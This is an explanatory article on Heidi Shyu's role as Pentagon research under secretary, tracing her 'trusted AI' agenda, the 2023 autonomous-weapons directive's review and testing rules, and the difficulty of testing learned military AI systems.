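# Heidi Shyu on testing, evaluation and trust in military AI and autonomous weapons

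## Shyu's office and what she meant by trusted AI, 2021–2022

Heidi Shyu, an American engineer, was Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, from July 2021 to January 2025. In her first year she argued that the armed forces needed "trusted" artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy, and she promised evidence to support that description. The promise became more important in January 2023, when a revised Pentagon directive made the holder of her office one of three officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development.

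Shyu had both built and bought military equipment before she took the job. She worked for Hughes Aircraft, Litton Industries and Grumman before holding several management posts at Raytheon, according to the American Institute of Physics. At Raytheon she managed the electromagnetic systems laboratory, directed work on radar and electronic-warfare sensors for the F-35 fighter and oversaw the company's unmanned aircraft, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported when President Biden nominated her. She then ran the Army's acquisition system, first as acting head from June 2011 and then as confirmed assistant secretary from September 2012 to January 2016. Her official biography, reproduced in *The Honorable Heidi Shyu* by the defence industry association NDIA, describes that job as overseeing Army weapons from research through test and evaluation to disposal. Since 2025 she has worked as a consultant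 and sat on advisory boards, including that of the drone maker General Atomics, according to a CV published by the Italian rocket company Avio (2026).

### What the post controls

In Title 10 of the U.S. Code, Congress made the research under secretary responsible for setting policy on and supervising all defence research and engineering, prototyping, experiments and developmental testing (testing during design). A separate official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test director), is responsible for operational testing, the trial of a finished system with real users.

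The research under secretary also does not decide what the Pentagon buys. Until 2018 a single under secretary handled both technology and purchasing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), Congress split the job because it wanted a technology chief who would take risks and have some latitude to fail. Since then the research under secretary has only advised the acquisition under secretary on whether a programme should pass its milestones or enter production.

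The research under secretary's power over spending is also limited. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) that the under secretary has no legal power to certify the budgets of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and so can do little when a service spends on other priorities. The under secretary is also chief technical adviser to the council that validates joint military requirements, but an official told GAO that the adviser cannot compel the council to act on the advice. So although Shyu could set policy for the early testing of an AI system and fund research into better methods, she could not order a service to buy the system or declare on her own authority that it was ready for combat.

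### Testing a machine that has learned its task

Suppose the Army wants a small drone that can find enemy supply trucks. Test and evaluation means running the drone under set conditions, measuring what it does and judging whether it is fit for use. In developmental testing, engineers fly it over a range at different heights and in different light, discover that it mistakes farm tractors for trucks, and fix the problem. In operational testing, soldiers fly it against an opposing unit that hides its trucks under nets and jams the radio link, and testers judge whether it can do the mission.

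Verification checks that the engineers built a drone to its specification, for example that it finds nine out of ten trucks from a kilometre away in daylight. Validation checks that the drone does what its users need. A drone that meets this specification can still be useless if the enemy moves its trucks at dusk. AI assurance is the wider job of gathering evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in its intended use. The evidence includes test results and records of how the developers trained the system and how well its crews understand it.

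How hard the job is depends on how the drone recognises a truck. In a programmed system, an engineer writes rules that define a truck as an object of a certain length, with a hot engine at one end and wheels a certain distance apart. A tester can read those rules and try cases on either side of each limit. In a learned system, developers show a model many thousands of labelled pictures, and training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the model's answers are right. The code contains no definition of a truck. If most of the trucks in the pictures stood on sand, the model may have learned partly to recognise sand, and a tester can't discover that by reading the numbers.

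The tester has to rely on trials, which are expensive. If a drone makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. (With an error rate of *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*.) A claim of fewer than one error in a thousand thus needs about 3,000 trials without an error. The result holds only for the conditions the trials sampled, so 3,000 flights over desert are poor evidence of how the drone will perform over snow. The same arithmetic applies to a programmed drone, but an engineer can often work out from its rules how it will behave in untested cases. A model retrained on new pictures is a different model, so the old results may no longer apply to it.

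A second difficulty is that an autonomous system's safety, performance and cybersecurity cannot be assessed separately. David Tate worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), he pointed out that different specialists can check a toaster's safety and its performance, but in a self-driving car the two depend on each other and on cybersecurity. He concluded that the usual sequence of engineering, developmental testing, operational testing and field testing could assure teams of people and autonomous machines only in the simplest cases. He compared this to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear.

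### The October 2021 interview

Three months after taking office, Shyu described her aim for AI in an interview, Defense One's *Pentagon's Top Science Official Adds to Tech-Breakthrough Wishlist* (2021). She said industry was already spending billions of dollars on AI and machine learning and billions more on autonomy, and her own task was to make sure "we converge on trusted AI ML, trusted autonomy". She also said the Pentagon had to move towards "affordable, attributable, survivable unmanned platforms", and that trusted AI and autonomy would be critical to that move.

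"Attributable" is probably a slip for "attritable", the Pentagon's word for a machine cheap enough to lose. The term is established for such aircraft and appears in the title of a Pentagon-sponsored survey, *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024). An "attributable" drone would be one whose owner an enemy could identify, which does not fit well with "affordable". "Attritable" also makes sense of her argument. A force that buys cheap drones in large numbers cannot give each one a pilot and a reliable radio link, so the drones must operate with less human control. If commanders do not trust the drones to do this, they will put a person back in charge of each one and lose much of the saving. Shyu did not spell out these steps, but they fit what she asked for the following spring. In May 2022 she told a special operations conference that she wanted AI able to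 fly autonomously in contested airspace, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD Under Secretary Seeks New Cyber Sensor, Autonomous Flight System* (2022).

The Defense One reporter interprets Shyu's approach as putting testing, safety and careful use ahead of rushing out new capabilities, and contrasts this with the habits of most technology firms. Shyu mentions neither testing nor safety in the remarks on AI that the article quotes. She was candid about the limits of her office's influence, saying that a service ultimately has to put a technology into its own budget.

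### The memo of February 2022

Shyu had expected to shorten the Pentagon's list of 11 priority technologies, but she expanded it to 14. She published the new list on 1 February 2022 in a memo, the Department of Defense's *USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition* (2022). She sorted these "critical technology areas" into three groups. The *Statement of Honorable Heidi Shyu* (2022), given to a Senate subcommittee that April, explained why each group needed a different approach.

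| Group | Areas | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Seed areas of emerging opportunity | Biotechnology; quantum science; future wireless networks; advanced materials | Fund early research that could transform later conflicts |
| Effective adoption areas | Trusted AI and autonomy; integrated networks; microelectronics; space; renewable energy; advanced computing and software; human-machine interfaces | Bring in technology from a strong commercial sector |
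| Defence-specific areas | Directed energy; hypersonics; integrated sensing and cyber | Lead the research, because the military need is particular to defence |

"Trusted AI and Autonomy" is thus among the technologies the Pentagon should mostly adopt from industry. That matches the interview, and it was reasonable for the underlying technology because industry was spending so much more. It works less well for evidence of how the technology performs in military use, since a company that sells image recognition to warehouses has no reason to test its model on camouflaged trucks under radio jamming. That evidence would have to come from the Pentagon or a contractor it paid.

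In the one-paragraph entry, Shyu defined AI as the software engineering discipline of extending what applications can do to include tasks "that currently require human intelligence". She defined machine learning as the part of AI that trains models on example data, simulations or real-world experience instead of having a programmer write the instructions directly. Autonomy is the engineering discipline that expands what robots can do "while limiting the need for human interaction".

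By these definitions, AI and autonomy are separate. A drone that follows a programmed route and photographs whatever lies below has some autonomy but hardly any AI, while a model that marks possible trucks on an operator's screen is AI with hardly any autonomy. The hard case for testers is a drone with both, which acts on a model's output without a person checking it first.

The paragraph ends with a commitment that, as the technologies mature, the department "will focus on evidence-based AI-assurance and enabling operational effectiveness". Shyu named no test, standard or responsible office. She was more specific in her entry on advanced computing and software, where she called for software that developers have tested "using processes that establish confidence in its performance", and for continuous testing alongside continuous development.

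### Trusted and trustworthy

Shyu defined AI, machine learning and autonomy in that paragraph, but she did not define "trusted". The word has two easily confused meanings. It can mean that a system deserves trust, as a drone does if it reliably finds trucks and leaves ambulances alone, or that people trust it, as the drone's crew and their commander might. Either can be true without the other. Tate gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max, which American Airlines brought back into service with the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother on board. Their presence may well have reassured passengers, but it gave regulators no evidence about the aircraft.

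People sometimes leave a machine idle when they should rely on it, or defer to it when they should not. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) calls these errors "disuse" and "misuse". A military force needs calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the system has proved to be, so more trust is an improvement only where people have been trusting too little.

Both meanings were current in the defence debate when Shyu took office. *Trusted Partners*, a February 2021 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treated trust as an attitude. It described the military's hope of using intelligent machines as partners that human operators trust, and noted open questions about how people come to trust such machines in high-risk settings. Two months later, Tate wanted to drop the word altogether. The research under secretary's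 office had paid for his study, though his views were not official policy.

Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that, when used correctly, it dependably does its job well and does nothing undesirable, and that the people it is meant to work with will dependably use it correctly. Engineers tend to leave out the last condition. Tate cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary clinical practice raised costs without finding more cancers. Similarly, the drone's recogniser can be very good and still fail if a tired operator approves every target it proposes.

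Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. This requires deciding whose confidence counts, how much confidence the risks demand, and how much the evidence supports. Developers can set out the answers in an assurance case, a structured argument that ties each claim about the system to its evidence. Testing is meant to supply that evidence. Tate also argues that no one can "build in" trust through design and testing alone, because a commander, an operator, Congress and the public each need different things before they will, or should, rely on a machine.

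Calling a technology area "Trusted AI" encourages the mistake Tate warned about, because it makes trust look like a feature that a supplier can deliver. Shyu's other phrase, "evidence-based AI-assurance", is much closer to his vocabulary and supports the better reading, that people should trust a system because evidence has shown it deserves trust. But Shyu answered none of his three questions in the memo. She did not say how much evidence would be enough, or who would judge it. The second omission matters more because Congress divided the work between her office, which supervised developmental testing, and the operational test director, who judged operational performance.

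A six-page memo on 14 technologies is not a test standard. According to Tate, the right amount of evidence depends on the system and the risk, so no single figure could have worked for both a supply robot and a missile. Shyu could still have named the official who would decide, or said what should happen when the evidence fell short.

That last gap follows from the purpose she gave to trust. In the memo she called trusted AI and trusted autonomous systems "imperative to dominate future conflicts", and in the interview she said they make cheap unmanned platforms possible. She treated trust as a condition of military advantage, to be achieved so that forces can use the machines, and in neither place did she present a lack of trust as a reason to hold a system back. The memo also promises policies that encourage "innovation and risk taking", in keeping with what Congress wanted from the post.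 Trust and risk taking are compatible as long as the evidence arrives on time. When it does not, Tate argued, the military must either field systems of unknown trustworthiness or accept limits on what it can do. In her statements of 2021 and 2022, Shyu did not say which she would choose.

Soon after Shyu left office, her successor, Emil Michael, cut the 14 areas to six and replaced "Trusted AI and Autonomy" with "Applied Artificial Intelligence", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities*. He said the long list diluted attention, and he did not single out the word "trusted". But when Michael (2026), in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, described the new area to a House subcommittee, he spoke of faster decisions, an "AI-first enterprise" and 1.4 million users of the department's AI platform, and said nothing comparable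 to Shyu's sentence on assurance. A change of heading is weak evidence about testers' daily work, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the office for developmental testing still reported to the research under secretary in early 2026.

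## The 2023 directive and the research under secretary's part in approving autonomous weapons

In her memo of February 2022, Shyu did not say who would judge whether the evidence for a trusted system was good enough. The Department of Defense named the judges for autonomous weapons on 25 January 2023, when it reissued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The research under secretary was one of them. The office of the Under Secretary for Policy originated the directive and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed it, so it is poor evidence of what Shyu thought, but it does show what her office had to do for the last two years of her term.

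Michael Horowitz, the policy official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). The directive sets out a procedure and, he added, does not ban any weapon. Under its own rules, the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years, so this one was due for renewal. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that the White House ordered a further review and update in 2026.

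### How the research under secretary gained a vote

The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also required three officials to review a weapon before formal development and again before fielding: the policy under secretary, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The acquisition under secretary also oversaw test standards and developmental testing, so the official responsible for a weapon's early tests had a vote on whether to field it.

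Congress eliminated that post by splitting it, formally effective 1 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Plan to Split Acquisition Duties*. The directive did not reflect the change for almost five years. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2022, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, cited the defunct post as an obvious example of why the policy needed an update.

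The 2023 directive divided the old post's vote between two under secretaries, one for each stage of review. Paul Scharre, who led the 2012 drafting group, explains in his line-by-line commentary *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the research under secretary votes in the review before development and the acquisition under secretary votes in the review before fielding. The policy under secretary kept a vote at both stages, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the Chairman.

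The division suits the research under secretary's existing work. The post's charter, which the Department of Defense issued in 2020 as *Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering*, already called for the holder to assess whether a major programme's developmental test plans were sufficient at Milestone B, the decision that opens formal development. But the charter called for the same assessment at Milestone C, when a programme moves towards production, which could also have justified giving the post a vote at both stages.

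### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the 2023 directive's glossary, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised systems count too, although they allow an operator to step in and stop an engagement that they have begun without permission. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on them, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

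Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the software is. CSIS gives the example of the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that circles over a region for up to nine hours, compares the radar signals it receives with an onboard library and attacks a source that matches. It is an autonomous weapon although it needs no machine learning. A new missile that uses a learned model to steer towards a ship that an officer has chosen is semi-autonomous.

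All these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase unchanged since 2012. The Congressional Research Service explains this as broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand, or unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a drone that only looks for supply trucks. If the Army adds a warhead, the drone comes under the directive, and the next step is to decide whether it needs the senior review.

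### The four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that are very fast or very numerous. They may select only materiel, the military term for equipment as opposed to people.
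3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again selecting only materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new. Scharre noted that it lacks the limit to time-critical or saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. The 2023 directive also widened the exemption for defending people. Scharre reads the 2012 wording as requiring the weapon to be in the same place as military personnel, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 wording allows a supervisor to be elsewhere on the network.

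The 2023 directive changed the review exemption for semi-autonomous weapons in a way that matters for the cheap drones Shyu wanted. The 2012 exemption required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not begin choosing its own targets if it lost communications. The 2023 exemption omits this requirement but excludes any weapon with an autonomous mode. A drone designed to pick its own targets when the enemy jams its link has such a mode, so it needs the review unless another exemption applies.

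### The review, step by step

A military service first decides whether its proposed weapon needs the review. If it relies on an exemption, it should document that decision before formal development and again before fielding, and the acquisition under secretary must ensure that the Pentagon's purchasing rules require this. Scharre describes the change as creating a box to check, because programmes could previously move through the acquisition system without anyone having to consider whether they needed the review.

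If the weapon needs the review, the service sends a request to the policy under secretary. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, created in 2023, then prepares the case but makes no decisions. It includes representatives of the policy, research and acquisition under secretaries, the general counsel, the operational test director, the Chief Digital and AI Officer and the Joint Staff. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* quotes Horowitz as saying that the group's job is to "put the paper package together".

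The policy under secretary, the research under secretary and the Vice Chairman must then all approve the weapon before it enters formal development. That stage begins at Milestone B for a major programme and after the preliminary design review for others. Laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments come earlier, and Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work. Shyu's office could therefore pay for experiments with an autonomous weapon without senior review.

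Before fielding the weapon, the service needs a second set of approvals, this time from the acquisition under secretary instead of the research under secretary, along with the other reviewing officials. "Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use by any route, including as a prototype. The Department of Defense requires both reviews for a weapon that it will develop and then field. The directive's wording suggests that a finished weapon bought from a company would need only the fielding review, which doesn't require the research under secretary's approval. This gap could matter because Shyu had listed AI and autonomy among the technologies to adopt from industry.

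A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. In 2022 Allen had asked whether every retraining of a machine-learning model would restart the process, which he thought could make an already very difficult process impossible to complete. Under the new text, routine retraining does not necessarily restart it, but the drafters did not specify how much change counts as "substantially" different.

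The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 directive described the three reviewers as requesting a waiver together, but since 2023 any one of the four officials involved in the two reviews may request one. The 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version omits that restriction, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. The testing rules are also outside the section the Deputy Secretary can waive, so on a plain reading a waiver removes the need for senior approval but not the duty to test.

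### What the reviewers verify

The reviewers have seven things to verify at each stage, up from five before development and six before fielding in 2012.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits of time and place | The design keeps engagements within the limits commanders intend; otherwise the weapon stops or gets more operator input | No separate item |
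| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design addresses and minimises them | Safety and security measures are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability in realistic conditions | Testing assesses these qualities in realistic conditions and has shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
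| Use by crews | No separate item | Two items: crews have and use adequate training and doctrine; trained operators can readily understand the interface |
| AI, where present | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles and strategy | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

None of the items reviewed before development requires a test result. The testing item calls for test plans, and the AI item calls for plans for compliance. The items on human judgment, limits of time and place, risks to non-targets and failures concern the system's design. A service might support its design with results from a prototype, but the directive does not require them. Only the preliminary legal review has to be finished before development begins.

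This is reasonable because a weapon that has not entered formal development does not yet exist in the form that soldiers will use. The plans must also meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. A weapon that could kill many bystanders therefore needs a more demanding test plan than one that could only waste a round. Tate had argued for this kind of sliding scale. The directive puts no numbers on the scale, and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. Scharre also points out that the general testing policy used to "ensure" that weapons work as expected and now aims to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do, which he calls a softer requirement.

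The research under secretary therefore approves a weapon on the basis of planned tests, and the acquisition under secretary later helps decide whether those tests have produced the evidence needed. At that later stage, Shyu's office oversaw the developmental tests, had a seat on the working group and could advise the acquisition under secretary. But if the tests of a weapon she had approved went badly, she could not block its fielding. The operational test director, whose office knows most about performance in realistic conditions, has no vote at either stage.

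### The research under secretary's other duties

Paragraph 2.3 gives the research under secretary continuing duties that may matter more than a single vote. The under secretary oversees the setting of standards and metrics for developmental testing, safety certification and reliability assessment, with particular attention to unintended engagements and interference by outsiders. The under secretary also oversees and evaluates the developmental tests, and maintains the certification and training of the Pentagon's testers. Scharre welcomed this last duty because the department cannot do the required testing without qualified people. The under secretary also works with the operational test director and the service concerned to provide for monitoring that detects when changes in a weapon's design or surroundings require new tests.

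The research under secretary must also oversee the development of new test methods and of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre expected the thresholds to help determine how safe and reliable an autonomous weapon must be to gain approval. Shyu's memo had left that question open. The directive made her office responsible for it but set no figure or deadline.

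The research under secretary shares responsibility for AI with the Chief Digital and AI Officer, a post created in 2022. The under secretary oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that are not AI, and the Chief Digital and AI Officer issues guidance on testing the AI. Together they must turn the Pentagon's AI ethical principles into requirements that testers can check. One principle is that AI should be "governable", which includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A testable version might be that an operator can stop the weapon within two seconds in 99 of 100 trials.

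The division is harder to apply to an actual weapon than to write down. On an armed drone, the motor and fuze would fall to the research under secretary, and guidance for testing the target recogniser to the other office. But if the motor shakes the camera, the recogniser makes more mistakes, and testers who examine each part alone may miss the problem. This is a version of Tate's objection to assessing safety, performance and cybersecurity separately. The two offices and the operational test director must, however, coordinate on common test tools.

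### The testing rules

The testing requirements in Section 3 of the directive apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Weapons exempt from the senior review must therefore still be tested. Horowitz likewise described the review as an addition to the usual requirements in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024).

Every weapon must go through verification and validation of its hardware and software, then realistic developmental and operational testing. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and test the weapon's resistance to cyberattack. If the weapon contains AI, they must also check that it is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram it with new data.

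Testing continues after the initial operational test. The Pentagon collects data from the weapon, and testers check that later changes have not degraded its critical safety features. They also look for new "operating states". A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack, might have states for searching, tracking, waiting for confirmation and attacking. If a software update allowed it to go directly from tracking to attacking, the states would be the same but the permitted moves between them would have changed. Under Section 3, the operational test director decides whether such a change requires a new operational test of the whole weapon.

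### Three weapons on the flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for deciding which weapons need the senior review. An official checks whether an earlier approval covers the weapon, whether its users intend it only for semi-autonomous use, and whether any of the exemptions for defence or non-lethal force applies. If any answer is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process instead.

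A gun on a crewed ship detects incoming missiles, chooses which to shoot first and fires, while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. The gun is autonomous because it selects its own targets, but it is exempt because an operator supervises it, it shoots at missiles, and it protects a ship with people aboard from a fast attack. If the Navy also wanted the gun to pick out people in small boats, the exemption would no longer apply, because people are not materiel.

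An officer identifies an enemy frigate 100 kilometres away and launches a missile, which switches on its seeker near the end of the flight and homes in. The missile counts as a semi-autonomous weapon, and is exempt from the directive's review, if the crew follows procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen ship. At 280 metres a second, the missile takes about six minutes to arrive. A frigate moving at 30 knots can travel about five and a half kilometres in that time, so the officer has to consider what other ships might be in that area when the seeker switches on. If the missile had a second mode for choosing the most valuable ship it found, it would need the review.

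An operator might mark out an area, enter a model of tank and launch a loitering munition that searches for 40 minutes and attacks the first tank that matches. The manufacturer might argue that the operator has selected a target group, namely all tanks of that model in the area. The 2012 directive did not define "specific target group", so this argument was possible. The 2023 glossary rules it out by defining the term as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excluding a particular model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the directive.

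An operator who selects a particular tank formation has reason to think that the tanks are there, that they belong to the enemy and that an attack would not endanger a village. If the operator instead enters only a model of tank, the munition finds whatever matches it, which could be an enemy tank about to fire, a captured one in friendly hands or a wreck with children playing on it. The weapon is autonomous in this second case because it selects the object to attack after launch, without a person. Just Security raises a less clear case, in which an operator selects a real formation but the tanks scatter before the weapons arrive.

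No exemption covers the tank-hunting munition, so it would have come to Shyu for review before formal development. She would have had to verify, among other things, that its design confined the attack to the chosen area and period, that its makers had accounted for the captured tank and the wreck, and that the test plan was adequate. If the plan called for 300 independent trials and the munition made no mistakes in them, testers could use the earlier 3/*n* formula to claim an error rate below about one in 100. The directive does not specify whether that rate is acceptable, but it made Shyu's office responsible for setting minimum thresholds for such risks.

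## Test facilities and methods for AI: what Shyu asked for and what was built

The 2023 directive made Shyu's office responsible for new test methods, tester training and minimum risk thresholds. That work required suitable ranges, simulators and data, as well as methods the armed services would accept. Yet in the remarks the trade press reported, Shyu said more about testing hypersonic missiles and joint prototypes than about testing AI. Her staff made most of the detailed case for AI testing.

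### What Shyu and her staff asked for

On 13 January 2022, shortly before she published her list of 14 priority technologies, Shyu told reporters that budget plans for fiscal 2023 would include a big boost in capacity for testing hypersonic weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI, Networks, Hypersonics Are the Pentagon's Top Research Priorities*. These weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound, so testing them takes special wind tunnels and very long ranges, which more funding can provide. That capacity would do little for people testing a drone that uses AI to find trucks. The drone can fly over an ordinary range, and its testers are more likely to lack pictures of the enemy's trucks, a realistic battlefield simulator and an agreed way to decide when they have tested enough.

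Shyu also discussed joint military experiments on 13 April 2023, when she previewed the National Defense Science and Technology Strategy at an online NDIA event. The strategy, published the following month, covered joint operations, the research workforce and moving successful prototypes into production, according to Albon (2023) in *Pentagon's Shyu gives 'sneak peek' of tech strategy focused on teaming*. She said the joint force's needs were driving her office's focus, "especially in prototyping [and] experimentation". She singled out the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, a series of demonstrations meant to fill urgent gaps in what the services can do together. The first demonstration concerned long-range fires.

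An experiment like this can show that a drone from one service can pass a target to another service's rocket launcher. It won't show how often the drone mistakes a tractor for a truck unless someone designs the experiment to measure that and keeps the data. Shyu's emphasis on experiments therefore suited the aim of getting technology to users quickly, but did not by itself supply the evidence she had promised for trusted AI. She also told a conference in Reston, Virginia, that her office had started looking for AI prototypes to accelerate. GovCIO Media's *DOD's Heidi Shyu Points to Joint Capabilities for AI Agility* mentions funding problems as an obstacle to timely research and testing.

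Kimberly Sablon, the principal director for trusted AI and autonomy in Shyu's office, was more specific in August 2024, when she told an industry conference that military AI had to withstand deliberate deception and work in both jungles and cities, according to the Department of Defense's *The Importance of AI* (2024). She promoted AI Passport, a software framework through which the Pentagon and companies could share datasets, models and evaluations. Slides on her directorate's work, the Department of Defense's *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, call for continuous adversarial testing from development to deployment, in which testers try to fool a system as an enemy would. They also list a new centre for measuring trust and a new academic centre for testing autonomous systems among the projects that the directorate would support "as funding allows".

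### Why the usual sequence of tests breaks down

The Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two separate phases. An aircraft must pass developmental testing before operational testing, and it returns to the first phase if it fails the second. This worked well for most weapons over some 70 years, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). The committee concluded that the process fails for AI, and found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to test AI and keep it working. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this".

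Testing is difficult partly because there are so many possible conditions. If testers vary ten things about the drone's surroundings, such as the light, the terrain and the type of camouflage, and each has four settings, there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations. At 100 flights a day, testing each combination once would take almost 29 years. Statisticians can choose a few dozen flights that include every *pair* of settings at least once. Testers will then see a fault that always appears when, say, dusk and netting coincide, but they may miss one that also requires snow.

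Engineers can often fill such gaps for a conventional machine, since a missile that flies well at 10 and at 20 degrees will probably fly well at 15. This reasoning is much weaker for a learned model, whose output can change sharply after a small change in its input. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because of this sensitivity, the opacity of some models and their dependence on training data. The guidebook does not cover AI that follows rules written by people, which it calls "just software" from a tester's point of view.

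The National Academies committee was certain that deployed models would encounter conditions absent from their training data, and that developers would have to retrain them as conditions changed. Testers must then try each new version in both the old and new conditions, because a drone that has learned to see through a new kind of net may have become worse at recognising uncovered trucks. If developers release a new version every day, testers will need 3,000 faultless trials, the number calculated earlier, every day.

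Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects wartime updates to come within hours or days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He suggested that combat units might have their own qualified AI testers, since they could not always send a system back to a central facility. The National Academies committee reached a similar view because forward units may lack the fast data links that commercial retraining systems depend on. Testers in a unit would know the local conditions, but it would be harder for them to report bad news to their own commander, who wants the system back in use.

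### The dogfighting program

A computer can simulate thousands of drones overnight, which seems to solve the problem of numbers, but the results are only as good as the simulated world. A case from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, shows one way they can mislead.

DARPA developed a program for dogfighting, or close combat between aircraft, that easily beat a human pilot in a digital simulation. DARPA then installed it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot, who could disable the program, take the controls and land. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said many of the novel behaviours that had excited people in simulation were reasons for the test pilots to "shut off the autonomy and kill the test right from the beginning", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

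Wallin presented this as a problem of user acceptance, but his account fits two different faults. The manoeuvres may have been dangerous in a real aircraft, for example because they took it too close to its opponent. In that case the pilots were right, and the developers needed to change the simulator or the goals they had set the program. Or the manoeuvres may have been safe but strange, in which case the pilots were relying on the program too little and needed training and experience with it. Wallin's account is second-hand and doesn't give the number of flights or shutdowns, so it doesn't show which fault was more common or how often either occurred.

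Under both explanations, the simulated victory was poor evidence of how the program would perform with a crew. No pilot was aboard the simulated aircraft to refuse a manoeuvre, so a tactic could score well even if no pilot would tolerate it. Wallin recommended bringing operators into development and early tests instead of waiting for operational testing. That would have let the developers learn which manoeuvres pilots would reject before building a programme of flights around them.

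### A centre for measuring trust

In August 2023 Sablon announced the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), a project aimed at this boundary between machine and user. It would have about $20 million and start before the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on 'calibrated trust' in AI*. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute would coordinate it. Sablon wanted testers and researchers to agree on a standard process for producing evidence of assurance and measuring trust, so that companies would know what the Pentagon expected of them. She planned to fund the centre through fiscal 2024 and hoped to sustain it in the 2025 budget.

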